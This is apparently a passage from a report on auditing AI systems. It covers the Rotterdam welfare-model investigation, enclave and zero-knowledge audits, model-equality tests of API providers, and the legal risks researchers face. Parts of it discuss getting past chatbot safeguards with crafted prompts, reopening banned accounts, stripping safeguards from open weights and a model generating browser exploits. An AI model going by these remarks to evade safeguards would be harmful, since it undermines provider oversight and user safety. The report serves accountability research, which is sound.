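Journalists investigating a welfare-fraud model in Rotterdam obtained much more. From 2017 to 2021, the city used the model to rank about 30,000 welfare recipients by their supposed risk of fraud, and it investigated roughly the top 1,000 each year. The consultancy Accenture, which Anthropic has since chosen as an embedded evaluator, helped build the model. *Suspicion Machines Methodology*, by Braun, Constantaras and colleagues, describes how the newsroom Lighthouse Reports examined the model in detail for an investigation it published with *WIRED* in 2023.

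The journalists sent freedom-of-information requests to governments across Europe. Rotterdam first gave them source code, a list of variables and its own evaluations, and later the trained model. It refused to release the training data for privacy reasons, but sent a web file with charts showing the distribution of each variable. The journalists found the actual records behind the charts, without names or postcodes, in the file's code.

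The city confirmed that this was a mistake and asked them to delete the data. After taking legal advice, they decided to keep it securely until publication. The process took nearly two years, and no other agency they approached disclosed as much. In *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms*, Feathers (2023) likewise found that most local governments were far less forthcoming.

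The model combined 500 decision trees and used 315 variables, including caseworkers' comments on people's appearance. The journalists first ran the real records through it and compared different groups' scores. They then made two copies of the data, identical except that everyone was a man in one and a woman in the other, and compared the scores. They did the equivalent for every other variable.

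The two methods produced different results. Parents were almost 1.7 times as common in the high-risk group as in the data overall. When the journalists changed only whether a person had a child, the factor fell to 1.09, so most of the difference came from other traits that parents tend to share. The raw difference in average scores between men and women was 0.01, but it grew to almost 0.02 when they changed only gender, because other differences between the two groups had offset part of the effect.

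With everything else equal, the model was 1.25 times as likely to flag women as men, and about 2.2 times as likely to flag people with poor Dutch as people who spoke it well. Combinations of traits had larger effects. The model was more than five times as likely to flag a migrant mother as a single Dutch man.

A list of flagged people would have shown only the raw differences. To isolate the effect of one trait, the journalists had to run the model themselves. Black-box access would have been enough only if they had known all 315 inputs and had realistic records to enter.

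Other findings came from the data and code. Age affected the score more than any other variable, yet the training data included only 52 people under 27, when a representative sample would have had about 880. The code also contained a script that testing the outputs could not have uncovered. It was meant to check whether the model flagged some groups too often, and the city confirmed that nobody had used it.

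The case is also relevant to the argument over OSI's definition, which would allow developers to describe private records instead of releasing them. Rotterdam meant to provide a similar description of its data but accidentally released the records too. The age chart alone might have revealed the shortage of young people in the data. However, the journalists needed whole records to see how the model scored realistic combinations of traits.

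They still lacked data on whether investigators had found fraud in each case, so they could show that the model flagged women more often, but not that it flagged more innocent women. That comparison was possible in the later investigation of Amsterdam's Smart Check. About half the people in the training data had broken the rules, compared with 21% in a random sample of recipients, so the exact rates would also have differed in real use.

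Rotterdam accepted the journalists' main findings and said its own tests had reached similar conclusions. According to a version of the story published by the Rainforest Journalism Fund, the city had already stopped using the model in 2021, after government-backed auditors found that people couldn't tell whether it had flagged them and that some of its data could lead to biased results.

### The case against releasing weights

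Open weights help people who misuse a model as well as those who audit it. If an audit finds that a closed model gives dangerous help, the developer can add a filter or withdraw the model the same day. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a safer version but can't recall the copies people have already downloaded. Users who run their own copy can also remove its safeguards.

In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* featured a report that GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update. The model produced one-click attacks on six releases for roughly $1,000 each. According to Mozilla, American policymakers debated banning open weights last summer and decided against it.

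Developers can open a model to auditors without releasing it to everyone. For its study of GLM-5.2, CAISI also tested versions of closed OpenAI and Anthropic models that had some safeguards switched off and weren't available to the public. NIST has also announced a research agreement between CAISI and OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops software for studying data and models without taking a copy.

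Giving auditors access to a closed model works well for those the developer is willing to admit. A government agency can get a closed model with its filters off, but a journalist or a foreign critic probably can't. Keeping weights closed therefore reduces misuse but lets developers choose who examines their models. That tradeoff may be acceptable for a model that could help someone attack a power grid, provided the developer can't turn away every critical auditor.

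The argument against publication is much weaker for a model like Rotterdam's, which can't help anyone write an exploit. A few people might learn from the published model which answers lower their score, but publishing the training data would expose private information about welfare recipients. The city could have released the model and let independent auditors study the training data under supervision.

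## Auditing a closed system without taking a copy

A city or company that won't publish its data or weights can still let an auditor run calculations on them. The auditor may also have data to keep secret, such as 1,000 test CVs that are much less useful once the hiring firm has seen them.

Usually either the developer or the auditor has to risk exposing confidential material, and it tends to be the auditor. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) reports no known case of an outside evaluator receiving a frontier model's weights just to keep a benchmark private. Evaluators instead send their tests to the developer's servers and rely on a promise that nobody will retain a copy. *Formally Verified ZDR AI Inference* (Kang, 2026) points out that customers have no evidence that the software enforces such promises. In November 2026 the security company Dragos reported privacy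 failures at several companies that run models for others, some involving requests marked "zero data retention". OpenRouter then stopped listing 125 services as eligible for such requests.

### Five forms of access

| Method | What the auditor learns | What the owner learns | Cost | Trust required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-site work | Whatever the owner shows, including things the auditor wasn't looking for | The auditor's questions, and any tests run on the owner's machines | Travel, vetting and staff time | The owner trusts the auditor not to leak; the auditor trusts the owner to show the real system |
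| API (an interface for sending queries) | Answers to the kinds of question it allows | Every test | Low | The auditor trusts the owner to use the right model and discard the tests |
| Remote execution | Results the owner has approved | The auditor's code and any tests in it | Setting up a server and reviewing each request | The auditor trusts the owner to load the real data |
| Secure enclave | The agreed result | The agreed result, if the parties choose to share it | Little extra computing on recent chips, but a lot of setting up and checking | Both trust the chip maker, the cloud company and the software inside |
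| Zero-knowledge proof | The result, and proof that a particular model produced it | Every test | Many times the normal computing | Both trust the mathematics and the software that implements it |

On-site work suits an auditor who doesn't yet know what to look for, but it is slow. OpenMined's *How to audit an AI model owned by someone else (part 1)* describes the US government's research data centres, where vetted researchers leave their electronics outside and analyse the data on a secure computer. They leave without their results, which an employee sends them after reviewing and running their code. An API takes much less work for repeated questions, but someone has to extend it whenever an auditor wants to ask a new kind of question.

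### Remote execution

OpenMined's free software, PySyft, lets an auditor ask new questions without visiting. For the hiring model, an audit would go like this:

1. The firm puts the model, training records and logs on a server it controls. It also uploads mock versions, with the same columns and formats but invented applicants.
2. The auditor downloads the mock files and writes code that calculates, say, the share of women each recruiter invited.
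3. The auditor tests the code on the mock files and submits it to the firm.
4. The firm reads the code, or checks it automatically, and approves or refuses it.
5. The server runs the approved code on the real records.
6. The auditor downloads the table of invitation rates. The applicants' records stay on the server.

The firm's reviewer has to consider the result as well as the code. If a recruiter saw only one woman, the invitation rate for women reveals whether she was invited. The reviewer could require at least ten people in each group, though this would lose some detail.

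Mock data also makes unexpected features of the real data harder to find. Invented records for Rotterdam's welfare model, for example, might have had an ordinary spread of ages and hidden the shortage of young people in the training data. An auditor should therefore ask for simple counts of every variable from the real data before writing anything more complex.

Remote execution can bring in data that the developer doesn't have. The hiring firm probably doesn't know whether the people its model rejected found other work, but a tax office might. OpenMined proposes loading both sets of records into a machine where each owner can veto any use of its own data. The auditor would learn how rejected applicants fared on average, without either owner handing its records to the other.

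OpenMined says it has worked with Twitter, Microsoft, Meta, Reddit and the US Census Bureau, among others. The best-documented pilots add a secure enclave, because ordinary remote execution lets the system's owner see everything in the auditor's code.

### How an enclave audit works

A secure enclave is an isolated part of a processor. The chip encrypts the enclave's memory, so even the company that owns the computer can't read it. The chip can also produce an attestation, a signed statement of which software is running.

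In the procedure Trask and colleagues describe, the model owner or the evaluator rents a cloud machine with an enclave and starts it with software they have both agreed on. The chip computes a hash, a short fingerprint, of each layer of that software and signs the hashes with a key that only it holds. The chip's manufacturer publishes certificates that let anyone check the signature.

Both parties then compare the fingerprints with the ones they expected. If the source code is public and always builds into exactly the same program, either party can build it and check whether the fingerprints match. Each party also includes a new random number in its request, so that nobody can pass off an old attestation as a current one.

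The owner sends the encrypted model to the enclave only after this step, and the evaluator does the same with the encrypted tests. Each reviews the code that the other wants to run. Once both approve, the enclave runs the tests, releases the results to the agreed recipients, and shuts down. The party that rented the machine can switch it off early but has no other special power.

The code may contain trade secrets, but hidden code could leak the tests. PySyft lets each side hide parts of its code if a checking program confirms that those parts use only functions from an approved list. The list might allow adding and multiplying numbers but not opening a network connection.

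### Pilots and prototypes

In 2024, OpenMined, the UK's AI Safety Institute (since renamed the AI Security Institute) and Anthropic tested a way to audit a closed system without taking a copy. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that the test used GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of a public biology dataset as stand-ins for the real secrets. The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on a call. Transferring the files, running the test and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, and people spent most of the rest agreeing on what to run.

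Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a prototype at Cambridge that publishes the signed result in a public log. They ran Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, in an Amazon enclave that had no graphics processor:

| Set-up | Words or word parts per second | Cost per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Enclave, ordinary processor | 1.84 | $5.80 |
| No enclave, ordinary processor | 2.04 | $2.61 |
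| No enclave, graphics processor | 202 | $0.12 |

Running the model in the enclave cost about 48 times as much as running it on a graphics processor, mostly because the enclave used an ordinary processor. The enclave itself roughly doubled the cost and slowed the model by a tenth. Memory limits also forced the researchers to compress the model, which lowered its score on a general knowledge test from 58.9% to 51.4%. They propose having an enclave certify that a compressed model came from the original, but the two could still behave differently, as they did on this test.

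Newer enclaves include graphics processors. In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced the first test in which both the model and the prompts were actually secret. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on unpublished prompts about subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. The prompts came from a reserve set kept by MLCommons, a benchmarking organisation, and no model had ever processed them. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own prompts about harmful content in the local context.

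Trask and colleagues report a computing overhead below 5%, though the figure comes from NVIDIA, which makes the chip. They don't publish Gemini's scores, so the public can learn about the method from the pilot but not how safe the model is.

*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), Google DeepMind's announcement of the pilot, says that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts." The technical paper, which the three co-wrote, includes more caveats. Rewriting the model to use only open-source components would have taken too much work, so nobody could check all of its code against an approved list. AVERI knew this and accepted it. Outsiders also couldn't rebuild the enclave's operating system exactly, and Google's own services signed and verified the attestation. Google was therefore the company being tested, the host and part of the checking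 process. The evaluators had much better protection than a promise not to keep their prompts, but they still had to trust Google more than the method requires in principle. Using a different cloud company and an independent verification service would clearly improve the next pilot.

Someone also has to inspect the enclave software for mistakes, which is expensive. NCC Group (2025), a security consultancy, needed ten consultants and 100 person-days to review Private AI Compute, a Google system for processing users' data in sealed machines, and even that review excluded the underlying AMD-based platform. Few evaluators could afford an enclave audit if each had to commission its own review, so it makes sense for many of them to share the same well-examined software.

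Hospitals have a similar problem, since they can't hand patient records to the developers of medical AI. In August 2026 Google Cloud and MLCommons launched a service that tests medical models inside enclaves without exposing the records or the model's code, as Mitchell (2026) reported in *Google Cloud & MLCommons launch secure MedPerf tests*. Many medical models fit on one machine, but the largest language models need many. The timing of messages between those machines could leak information about the model, according to the report on the 2024 pilot.

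### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets the hiring firm prove a statement about its model without revealing the model or relying on a special chip. The firm first publishes a commitment, a short string computed from all the weights. The string doesn't reveal the weights, and the firm can't find different weights that match it.

The auditor then submits a CV, and the firm returns a score with a proof that the committed model produced it. The proof would expose the substituted answers that simulated auditors missed when they had only the outputs. But the firm has to run the model on the CV, so in the systems described here the proof keeps the model secret from the auditor without hiding the CV from the firm.

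A proof is useful only if checking it is easier than repeating the calculation. Many systems achieve this by turning the calculation into polynomials. Two different polynomials of degree 1,000 can agree at no more than 1,000 points. If the firm cheats at any step, its polynomial will differ from the correct one, and a check at a random point will almost certainly reveal the difference. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) draws such points from about 2^124 possibilities. To keep the weights secret, a zero-knowledge system also masks the values it reveals with random numbers, in a way that still lets the check work.

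These proofs have improved quickly. In February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs*, by Pal, Zahran and colleagues, still described them as infeasible for large models. By November, Anthropic's FlashProve system worked on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400.7 billion parameters but uses only about 16 billion of them for any one token (a word or part of a word).

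The table gives published proving times. The figures for DeepProve are from *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026), those for zkLLM are from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), and the rest are from Solberg. The times come from different hardware and from proofs of different statements, so they show only the rough scale.

| System | Model | Proving time |
|---|---|---|
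| DeepProve | GPT-2, small to large versions | 104 to 526 seconds for 16 tokens, without a graphics processor |
| zkLLM | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 388 seconds for one run of the model |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400.7 billion parameters | About 220 seconds for 24 passages of 1,024 tokens |

Sable's proofs take 41 to 50 times as long as running the model. This delay is less of a problem for an audit than for a company serving millions of customers. If the auditor sent 1,000 pairs of CVs of 1,000 tokens each, proving all the results would take roughly 12 hours on one graphics processor and cost about $31. However, Sable's proofs aren't zero-knowledge. Solberg estimates that they would leak a closed model's weights after about 20,000 proofs, and recommends the system for open-weight models.

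FlashProve hides the weights, but by default each proof covers only the next token after a passage. That would be enough for a hiring model that answers "yes" or "no". For longer replies, such as a page of advice from a chatbot, an optional setting checks every token against a looser standard. FlashProve also doesn't check the random choices many services make when picking words, or detect whether someone has cut a reply short. A follow-up, *FlashProve-Next* (2026), aims to prove full replies from commercial services.

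Both systems also have to convert the model to whole numbers, because a proof needs one exact answer and ordinary AI hardware rounds numbers slightly differently depending on how it groups the work. Sable's version of Qwen2.5 picked a different next token from the original at 13.7% of positions. FlashProve's version of Maverick differed from the original at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. Unless the company serves the whole-number version to its customers, the proof will cover a slightly different model from the one they use.

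Proofs are still impractical for most audits of the largest models. Trask and colleagues estimate that frontier models have trillions of parameters. Solberg's longest proof covers 16,384 tokens, while an AI agent that works for hours can process millions. An agent also uses other programs, and a proof about the model doesn't cover what those programs did.

Checks that need less computation provide weaker guarantees. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* describes a method that commits to the record of a calculation in 5.8 milliseconds, then reveals the values along a path through the network. The auditor can check the result in about 12 milliseconds but has to see the weights on that path, which a company with a closed model may refuse to reveal.

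Developers could eventually prove statements about training too. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports that each 512-token check took 15.7 to 130.6 seconds on models with 0.125 to 13 billion parameters. Committing to the weights took another 124 to 142 seconds per billion parameters, or about half an hour for the largest model.

### Checking that people use the audited model

An audit is wasted if the auditor examines version 3 and the developer sells version 4. The simplest safeguard is for the auditor to put the model's fingerprint in the report. The developer can also publish a signed list of released versions, with fingerprints of each version's weights, standing instructions and filters. Customers who run the model on their own computers can then check their file directly against the list.

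People who use a model over the internet don't have its file, so they can't check its fingerprint themselves. Schnabl and colleagues propose running the public service in an enclave too. Before answering, the enclave compares the fingerprint of its loaded model with the one in the audit log, and stops if they differ. Each reply comes with an attestation that links it to the model and the model's audit result. If a rejected job applicant later sued, the employer could use the attestation to show which version had scored the CV. A zero-knowledge proof could provide the same link but would require much more computation.

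Without the company's cooperation, an auditor can compare samples of text. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a test for companies that sell access to open-weight models. The auditor runs the published weights to collect reference replies, sends the same prompts to the company, and measures how alike the replies are. Two replies are more alike the more positions they have in common. The distance between the reference model P and the service Q is

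MMD = E[k(p, p′)] + E[k(q, q′)] − 2E[k(p, q)].

Here k counts the positions at which two replies match, p and p′ are replies from the reference model, q and q′ are replies from the service, and E is the average over many pairs. If two reference replies match at 12 positions on average, two replies from the service at 14, and one of each at 10, the distance is 12 + 14 − 20 = 6. To test whether a distance of 6 could be due to chance, the auditor repeatedly shuffles all the replies into two random piles and recalculates the distance each time. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles produce a distance of 6 or more, the auditor concludes that the models differ.

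With ten replies to each of 25 prompts, the test detected compressed or watermarked models a median of 77.4% of the time. (A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that identifies text as machine-written.) It also detected further training on 1,000 examples more than half the time.

Gao and colleagues then tested 31 services from nine companies in the summer of 2024, using a stricter 1% threshold. They found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had published for its Llama models. Chance alone would account for well under one of those 11 at that threshold. All of Perplexity's services failed at least one test, as did several of Amazon's, while Microsoft's Azure and Together AI passed every test. One of the researchers, Percy Liang, co-founded Together AI. The paper discloses this and states that the companies didn't see the results before publication.

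Failing the check doesn't prove that a company cheated. It might have compressed the model to save money, added a watermark or made a mistake in its software, and some of these changes are harmless. But only two of the nine companies had disclosed changes that would affect the replies. Perplexity's version of one Llama model differed from the original about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo, another company's model, did. The services have changed since 2024, so these results shouldn't be used to choose a company now, but they show that an outsider can run such a check for less than a dollar.

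*DiFR* (2025) describes a later test by Zhu and colleagues that needs only one reply per prompt from the company. The auditor generates about 100 replies with the reference model and ranks the company's reply among them by probability. If the two models are the same, the ranks should be spread evenly from top to bottom. *DiFR* itself deals with cases where the auditor and the company share the random seed used to pick the model's words, which allows a closer comparison.

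Outsiders do not have reference weights for a closed model, so the auditor can instead save a few hundred replies during the audit and repeat the same prompts every month through an ordinary customer's account. The settings must match, because different standing instructions would also change the replies. A statistical test can show that something has changed, but to find out whether the change matters, the auditor would have to ask the company what it was or repeat part of the audit.

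### What the auditor still needs from people

Enclaves and proofs can't show whether the firm's files are complete or accurate. If the firm deleted 60 rejected women from its records before sealing them, the enclave would run the calculation correctly but still sign the wrong selection rate. The auditor needs an independent source to compare with the records, such as the employer's count of the applications it received. Documents also need an independent check, because a fingerprint proves that nobody has altered a risk assessment since a certain date, but not that its author believed it.

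The auditor also has to ask the right questions. Even a proof that Amsterdam's Smart Check treated nationalities equally would not have revealed its bias against full-time parents. Auditors often find such problems by following up on odd results, and each follow-up may need new code and a new round of approvals. At 28 minutes each, the pace of the 2024 pilot, twenty follow-ups would take more than nine hours.

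Only the company's staff can answer some questions, such as why it released a version before checking it for bias. An evaluator working inside the company is more likely to get those answers than one who receives a signed number. Trask and colleagues concluded from their pilots that legal agreements and code review now delay these audits more than computing does. A company that wants to stall can take a month to read 200 lines of code. Access agreements should therefore set a deadline for each approval and let the auditor publish a list of the requests the company refused.

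## Legal and contractual risks for outside researchers

Access agreements help only researchers a company has approved. Suppose a university researcher suspects that the hiring model gives women lower scores, and the firm sells accounts to anyone. The researcher opens an account, submits 1,000 pairs of CVs that differ only in the first name, and publishes the results. No law requires the firm's permission, but the researcher could face legal trouble at each step.

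### Opening the account

Anyone who opens an account with an AI company accepts its terms of service, a contract that usually lists forbidden uses. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) examined the policies of seven AI developers and found that they banned much of what safety researchers do, such as getting past a model's safeguards or making it produce hate speech. Companies write these bans to stop malicious users but rarely include an exemption for researchers.

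Swapping names on CVs would not break most rules of that kind, but the hiring firm could still forbid false applicant details, which would rule out the study.

Researchers can avoid the problem by testing a model they can download. Longpre and colleagues found that much outside testing concentrated on Meta's Llama models for this reason. But even Llama 2's licence ended a user's rights if the model's outputs were used in intellectual property litigation.

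### Suspensions, limits and cost

A researcher who breaks a company's terms of service is more likely to lose their account than to face a lawsuit. Longpre and colleagues knew of suspensions during public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney, most of them at Midjourney. One co-author, the artist Reid Southen, had shown that Midjourney's image generator could reproduce copyrighted material. The company banned him twice. He opened two more accounts to finish the project and lost those too, along with his subscription fees.

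Losing an account can also halt a researcher's other projects. Some researchers therefore choose less risky questions, such as testing a model's text output when its image output might be worse. Longpre and colleagues base this on conversations among people who did the research anyway, so they can't tell how many others gave up.

Query limits and prices restrict what a researcher can prove. At one cent per query, the three million failure-free tests needed to show a failure rate below one in a million would cost $30,000. Companies can also withdraw cheap access. Twitter, now X, ended its free interface for academics in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool for tracking posts, a year later (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*).

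### Computer-misuse law

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main American hacking law, forbids accessing a computer without authorisation or exceeding authorised access. Prosecutors can bring charges under it, and companies can sue. The risk to researchers depends largely on whether breaking a website's terms makes their access unauthorised.

The Supreme Court narrowed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), which concerned a police sergeant who took money to search a licence-plate database. The Court held that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because he was allowed to use the database, even though he used it for an improper purpose. A person exceeds authorised access by entering parts of a computer that are off-limits to them. The Court did not decide whether a contract can put something off-limits or only a technical barrier can.

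In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), an earlier case closer to the hiring example, academics wanted to test recruitment websites for discrimination by creating fictitious profiles, which the sites' terms prohibited. A federal court in Washington, D.C., ruled that this would not be a crime under the CFAA, but other courts don't have to follow that decision.

Researchers can comply with the CFAA and still lose a lawsuit for breach of contract. In *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn*, an appeals court found in 2022 that collecting data from public profiles probably didn't violate the CFAA. Later that year, the trial court ruled that hiQ, a data company, had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, and hiQ accepted a $500,000 judgment. A court might award much less against an academic who had caused no measurable loss, but few academics could comfortably pay for a legal defence.

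Since 2022 the Justice Department has told its prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. That policy doesn't stop a company from suing, and it may not cover tests for sex discrimination. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* points out that bias, inaccuracy and similar faults aren't necessarily security matters.

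### Copyright law

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits circumventing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. Software is copyrighted, so AI researchers worried that getting past a chatbot's safeguards might violate the law. They asked the Copyright Office, which considers exemptions every three years, to exempt research into whether AI systems are trustworthy.

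The Office refused in October 2024, but its reasons were mostly good news for the researchers. U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) concludes that the usual research methods don't fall under section 1201 at all:

- **New accounts.** Someone who opens another account after a ban is using a valid password, and most district courts have held that this isn't circumvention.
- **Rate limits.** Spacing out queries to stay within a limit is closer to obeying it than to breaking it, and OpenAI's own documentation explains how to do it.
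- **Safeguards.** A cleverly worded prompt goes through the same filters as any other prompt. It doesn't disable them.

The Office found that the real obstacle was companies' control of their own servers, which an exemption could not change. It also noted that the petitioners had given no concrete example of research that section 1201 had stopped. The government's telecommunications agency took a different position, according to Law360.

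If a company threatens a researcher under section 1201 for using these methods, the researcher can now cite the Office's reasoning, although a court could disagree with it. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, whose Hacking Policy Council had asked for the clarification, warns that breaking encryption could still be illegal if the research isn't about security. The Office also stressed that it was not endorsing the practice of opening new accounts after a ban, and doing so may still breach the contract.

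The petition period for the next round of exemptions closed on 24 August 2026, and supporters' first comments are due on 7 December, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026). The resulting exemptions will run until October 2030.

### Trade secrets and publication

American trade-secret law allows reverse engineering, which means working out how a product operates by examining it. A researcher who infers from a hiring model's scores that it penalises career breaks hasn't stolen a trade secret. But the firm's terms may forbid reverse engineering, which would make the same inference a breach of contract. A researcher who receives a leaked copy of the training data faces much greater legal risk, because the person who leaked it probably broke a duty of confidence.

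Researchers can be sued for publishing even simple, inexpensive research. In 2023 X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that had reported on hate speech on the platform. X alleged, among other things, that the group had broken its terms by collecting posts automatically, and sought compensation for lost advertising. A federal judge in California dismissed the case in March 2024, finding that X wanted to punish the group for its speech, and X appealed. The nonprofit had spent nearly eight months defending itself before the dismissal. A researcher working alone might have quickly withdrawn the report instead.

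Uncertainty also affects what researchers publish. Longpre and colleagues describe people who tell only close contacts about a serious flaw because they don't know what they can safely release. Other users remain exposed to the flaw, and nobody else can check the finding.

### The safe-harbour proposal

Longpre and colleagues want developers to offer a legal and a technical safe harbour. Under the legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue people who research its systems in good faith. It would treat their work as authorised under the CFAA, give up claims under section 1201, and waive any terms that forbid the research. Under the technical safe harbour, it would promise to make reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers' accounts, to review access requests independently, and to reinstate anyone suspended by mistake.

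Both would cover tests for output the usage policy forbids, as well as for ordinary security holes. In return, researchers could test only the systems the company lists, and would have to avoid harming users, report flaws promptly, and keep dangerous details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. Anyone who came across other people's data would have to stop, report it and delete all copies.

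In early 2024, Meta's and Anthropic's safe harbours gave each company "final and sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith. Such a safe harbour gives little protection to someone about to publish a result that embarrasses the company, so Longpre and colleagues propose letting researchers justify their conduct in court.

An honest company would give up little by promising not to sue researchers who follow the rules, because it could still sue anyone who broke them. A promise not to block researchers' accounts is harder to keep. A researcher testing whether a model will explain how to make a poison sends the same prompts as a poisoner, and the company may have to act before it knows which one sent them.

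Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities or nonprofits vet researchers and give them traceable access keys. Each organisation would be responsible for misuse of its keys. Meta has used the University of Michigan in a similar role for research on its social media data. A company could defeat the purpose by choosing only friendly organisations, so Longpre and colleagues want a public research programme to help choose them. Companies unwilling to share control over access could offer a transparent appeals process instead.

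No company can protect researchers from criminal law. Generating some kinds of images is illegal in certain countries whatever the purpose, and only governments can change that. The Federation of American Scientists has published a proposal for Congress to support independent AI safety research.

In 2025 many of the same people published a successor, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues), about what happens after a researcher finds a flaw. It proposes a standard form for reporting flaws and rules of conduct for the people who report them. It also proposes that developers run disclosure programmes that accept many kinds of flaw and protect those who submit them, and that a shared body pass reports on to every company affected. A prompt that defeats one chatbot's safeguards may also defeat others, so a researcher who tells only one company may leave the rest exposed.

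### Which companies have adopted it

There is little documented evidence that developers have adopted the 2024 safe harbour proposal. OpenAI read an early draft and extended its safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", though Longpre and colleagues still found the scope unclear. They found that other developers' safe harbours mostly covered traditional security problems, such as breaking into someone's account. Only OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney showed evidence of an appeals process for enforcement decisions.

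More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting a safe harbour for AI research, according to Stanford HAI. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs programmes that reward people for reporting security flaws, launched a standard version (SiliconANGLE, *HackerOne launches Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor*, 2026). Companies can adopt it instead of drafting their own text, but it protects a researcher only if the system's owner has adopted it. Researchers should check the terms in force on the day they start and save a dated copy.

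### Access as a legal right: Article 40

The European Union gives some researchers a right to data whether or not the company agrees. Article 40 of its Digital Services Act applies to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The research must concern "systemic risks" to the EU, such as harm to elections or fundamental rights.

The Act provides two routes. Researchers, including those at nonprofits, can get data that is already public on the platform. For non-public data they must become "vetted researchers", which requires them to:

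- belong to a research organisation and be independent of commercial interests;
- disclose who funds the project;
- show that they can keep the data secure and confidential;
- show that they need the data, and that the request is proportionate to a study of systemic risks;
- commit to publishing the results free of charge.

Applicants submit a request through an EU portal to a national regulator called a Digital Services Coordinator. The coordinator in the country where the platform has its EU base has 80 working days to decide. If it approves the request, it sends it to the platform, which then has 15 days to object that it doesn't have the data or that access would seriously endanger its security or trade secrets. If the platform objects, it must propose an alternative, and the coordinator decides.

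Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026), in *If at first you don't succeed*, describe their failed application for TikTok data. To study how paid political content spread on the platform during Romania's 2024 presidential election, they and a colleague requested posts, records of what users had reported, and TikTok's internal moderation guidelines. They applied through the Dutch regulator on 28 October 2025, the day the portal opened. Because TikTok's EU base is in Ireland, the Dutch assessment was only advisory. The Irish regulator refused the request on 19 February 2026.

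The application fell short on five of seven points. The team had not proved that its members were university researchers, because the documents were not in an official language of the Irish regulator. It had also given too little detail about data security, commercial independence, the data it needed and what it would publish. Goanta and Iamnitchi mostly blame themselves for treating a legal procedure like a grant application. They advise others to involve their university's lawyers, security staff and data protection officer from the start. This advice is sensible for a large university, but it suggests that small organisations will struggle to use Article 40.

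Regulators had received 49 applications for data access by 19 May 2026, some of them about AI features, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). A day later, Brandstätter reported in *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (2026) that nobody had yet obtained any data.

In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, its first fine under the Digital Services Act. Two of the grounds were misleading blue badges and a poor advertisement archive. The third was that X's terms barred eligible researchers from collecting public data themselves and its application process put up needless barriers. For eligible researchers, EU law therefore overrides the kind of contract term that defeated hiQ in California.

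Article 40 is starting to apply to AI products. In August 2026 the Commission added ChatGPT to its list of very large search engines (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). Bruns (2026), in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*, reports that the Commission chose this category because ChatGPT now includes search and the Act has no category for AI services. The Act's special duties apply four months after a company is notified, so researchers should be able to request ChatGPT data from around the end of 2026.

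The hiring model is far too small to qualify. The EU's AI Act does regulate it but gives outside researchers no right to data, as Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues (2024) point out in *Addressing the Regulatory Gap*. They want to extend data access to cover high-risk systems, and to give it to journalists and civil society groups as well.

### Why companies keep researchers out

Theft of the weights is the most serious risk for a frontier developer. A thief could keep the copy and remove its safeguards, as can anyone who downloads an open model. A company could therefore reasonably refuse to give a copy to even an honest researcher. The risk of theft doesn't justify banning tests through an ordinary account, since those tests never expose the weights.

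Outsiders can also copy a model by querying it. In *Auditing AI*, Cen, Fabrizio and colleagues note that anyone with unlimited queries could in theory reconstruct a model, and suggest that a cap on queries might be appropriate. Simple models are the easiest to copy. If the hiring firm's score were a weighted sum of 50 characteristics plus a constant, the scores of 51 well-chosen applications would reveal the whole formula. The scores of the researcher's 2,000 CVs could therefore let a competitor copy the firm's entire product, whereas 2,000 replies from a large language model would reveal only a tiny part of what it can do.

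Giving outside researchers access to chat logs can also put customers' privacy at risk. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and employers, and removing names from the logs may not hide who they are. In the Cambridge Analytica scandal, an academic used an app to collect data on as many as 87 million Facebook users, who had no say in whether to trust him, and the data ended up with a political consultancy.

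Some people will pose as researchers. If 10,000 people claimed a research exemption and 1% were lying, a company that believed everyone would protect the accounts of 100 people with bad intentions. A legal safe harbour based on a later review of conduct might help to punish them, but only after they had obtained the answers they wanted.

### METR's security incidents

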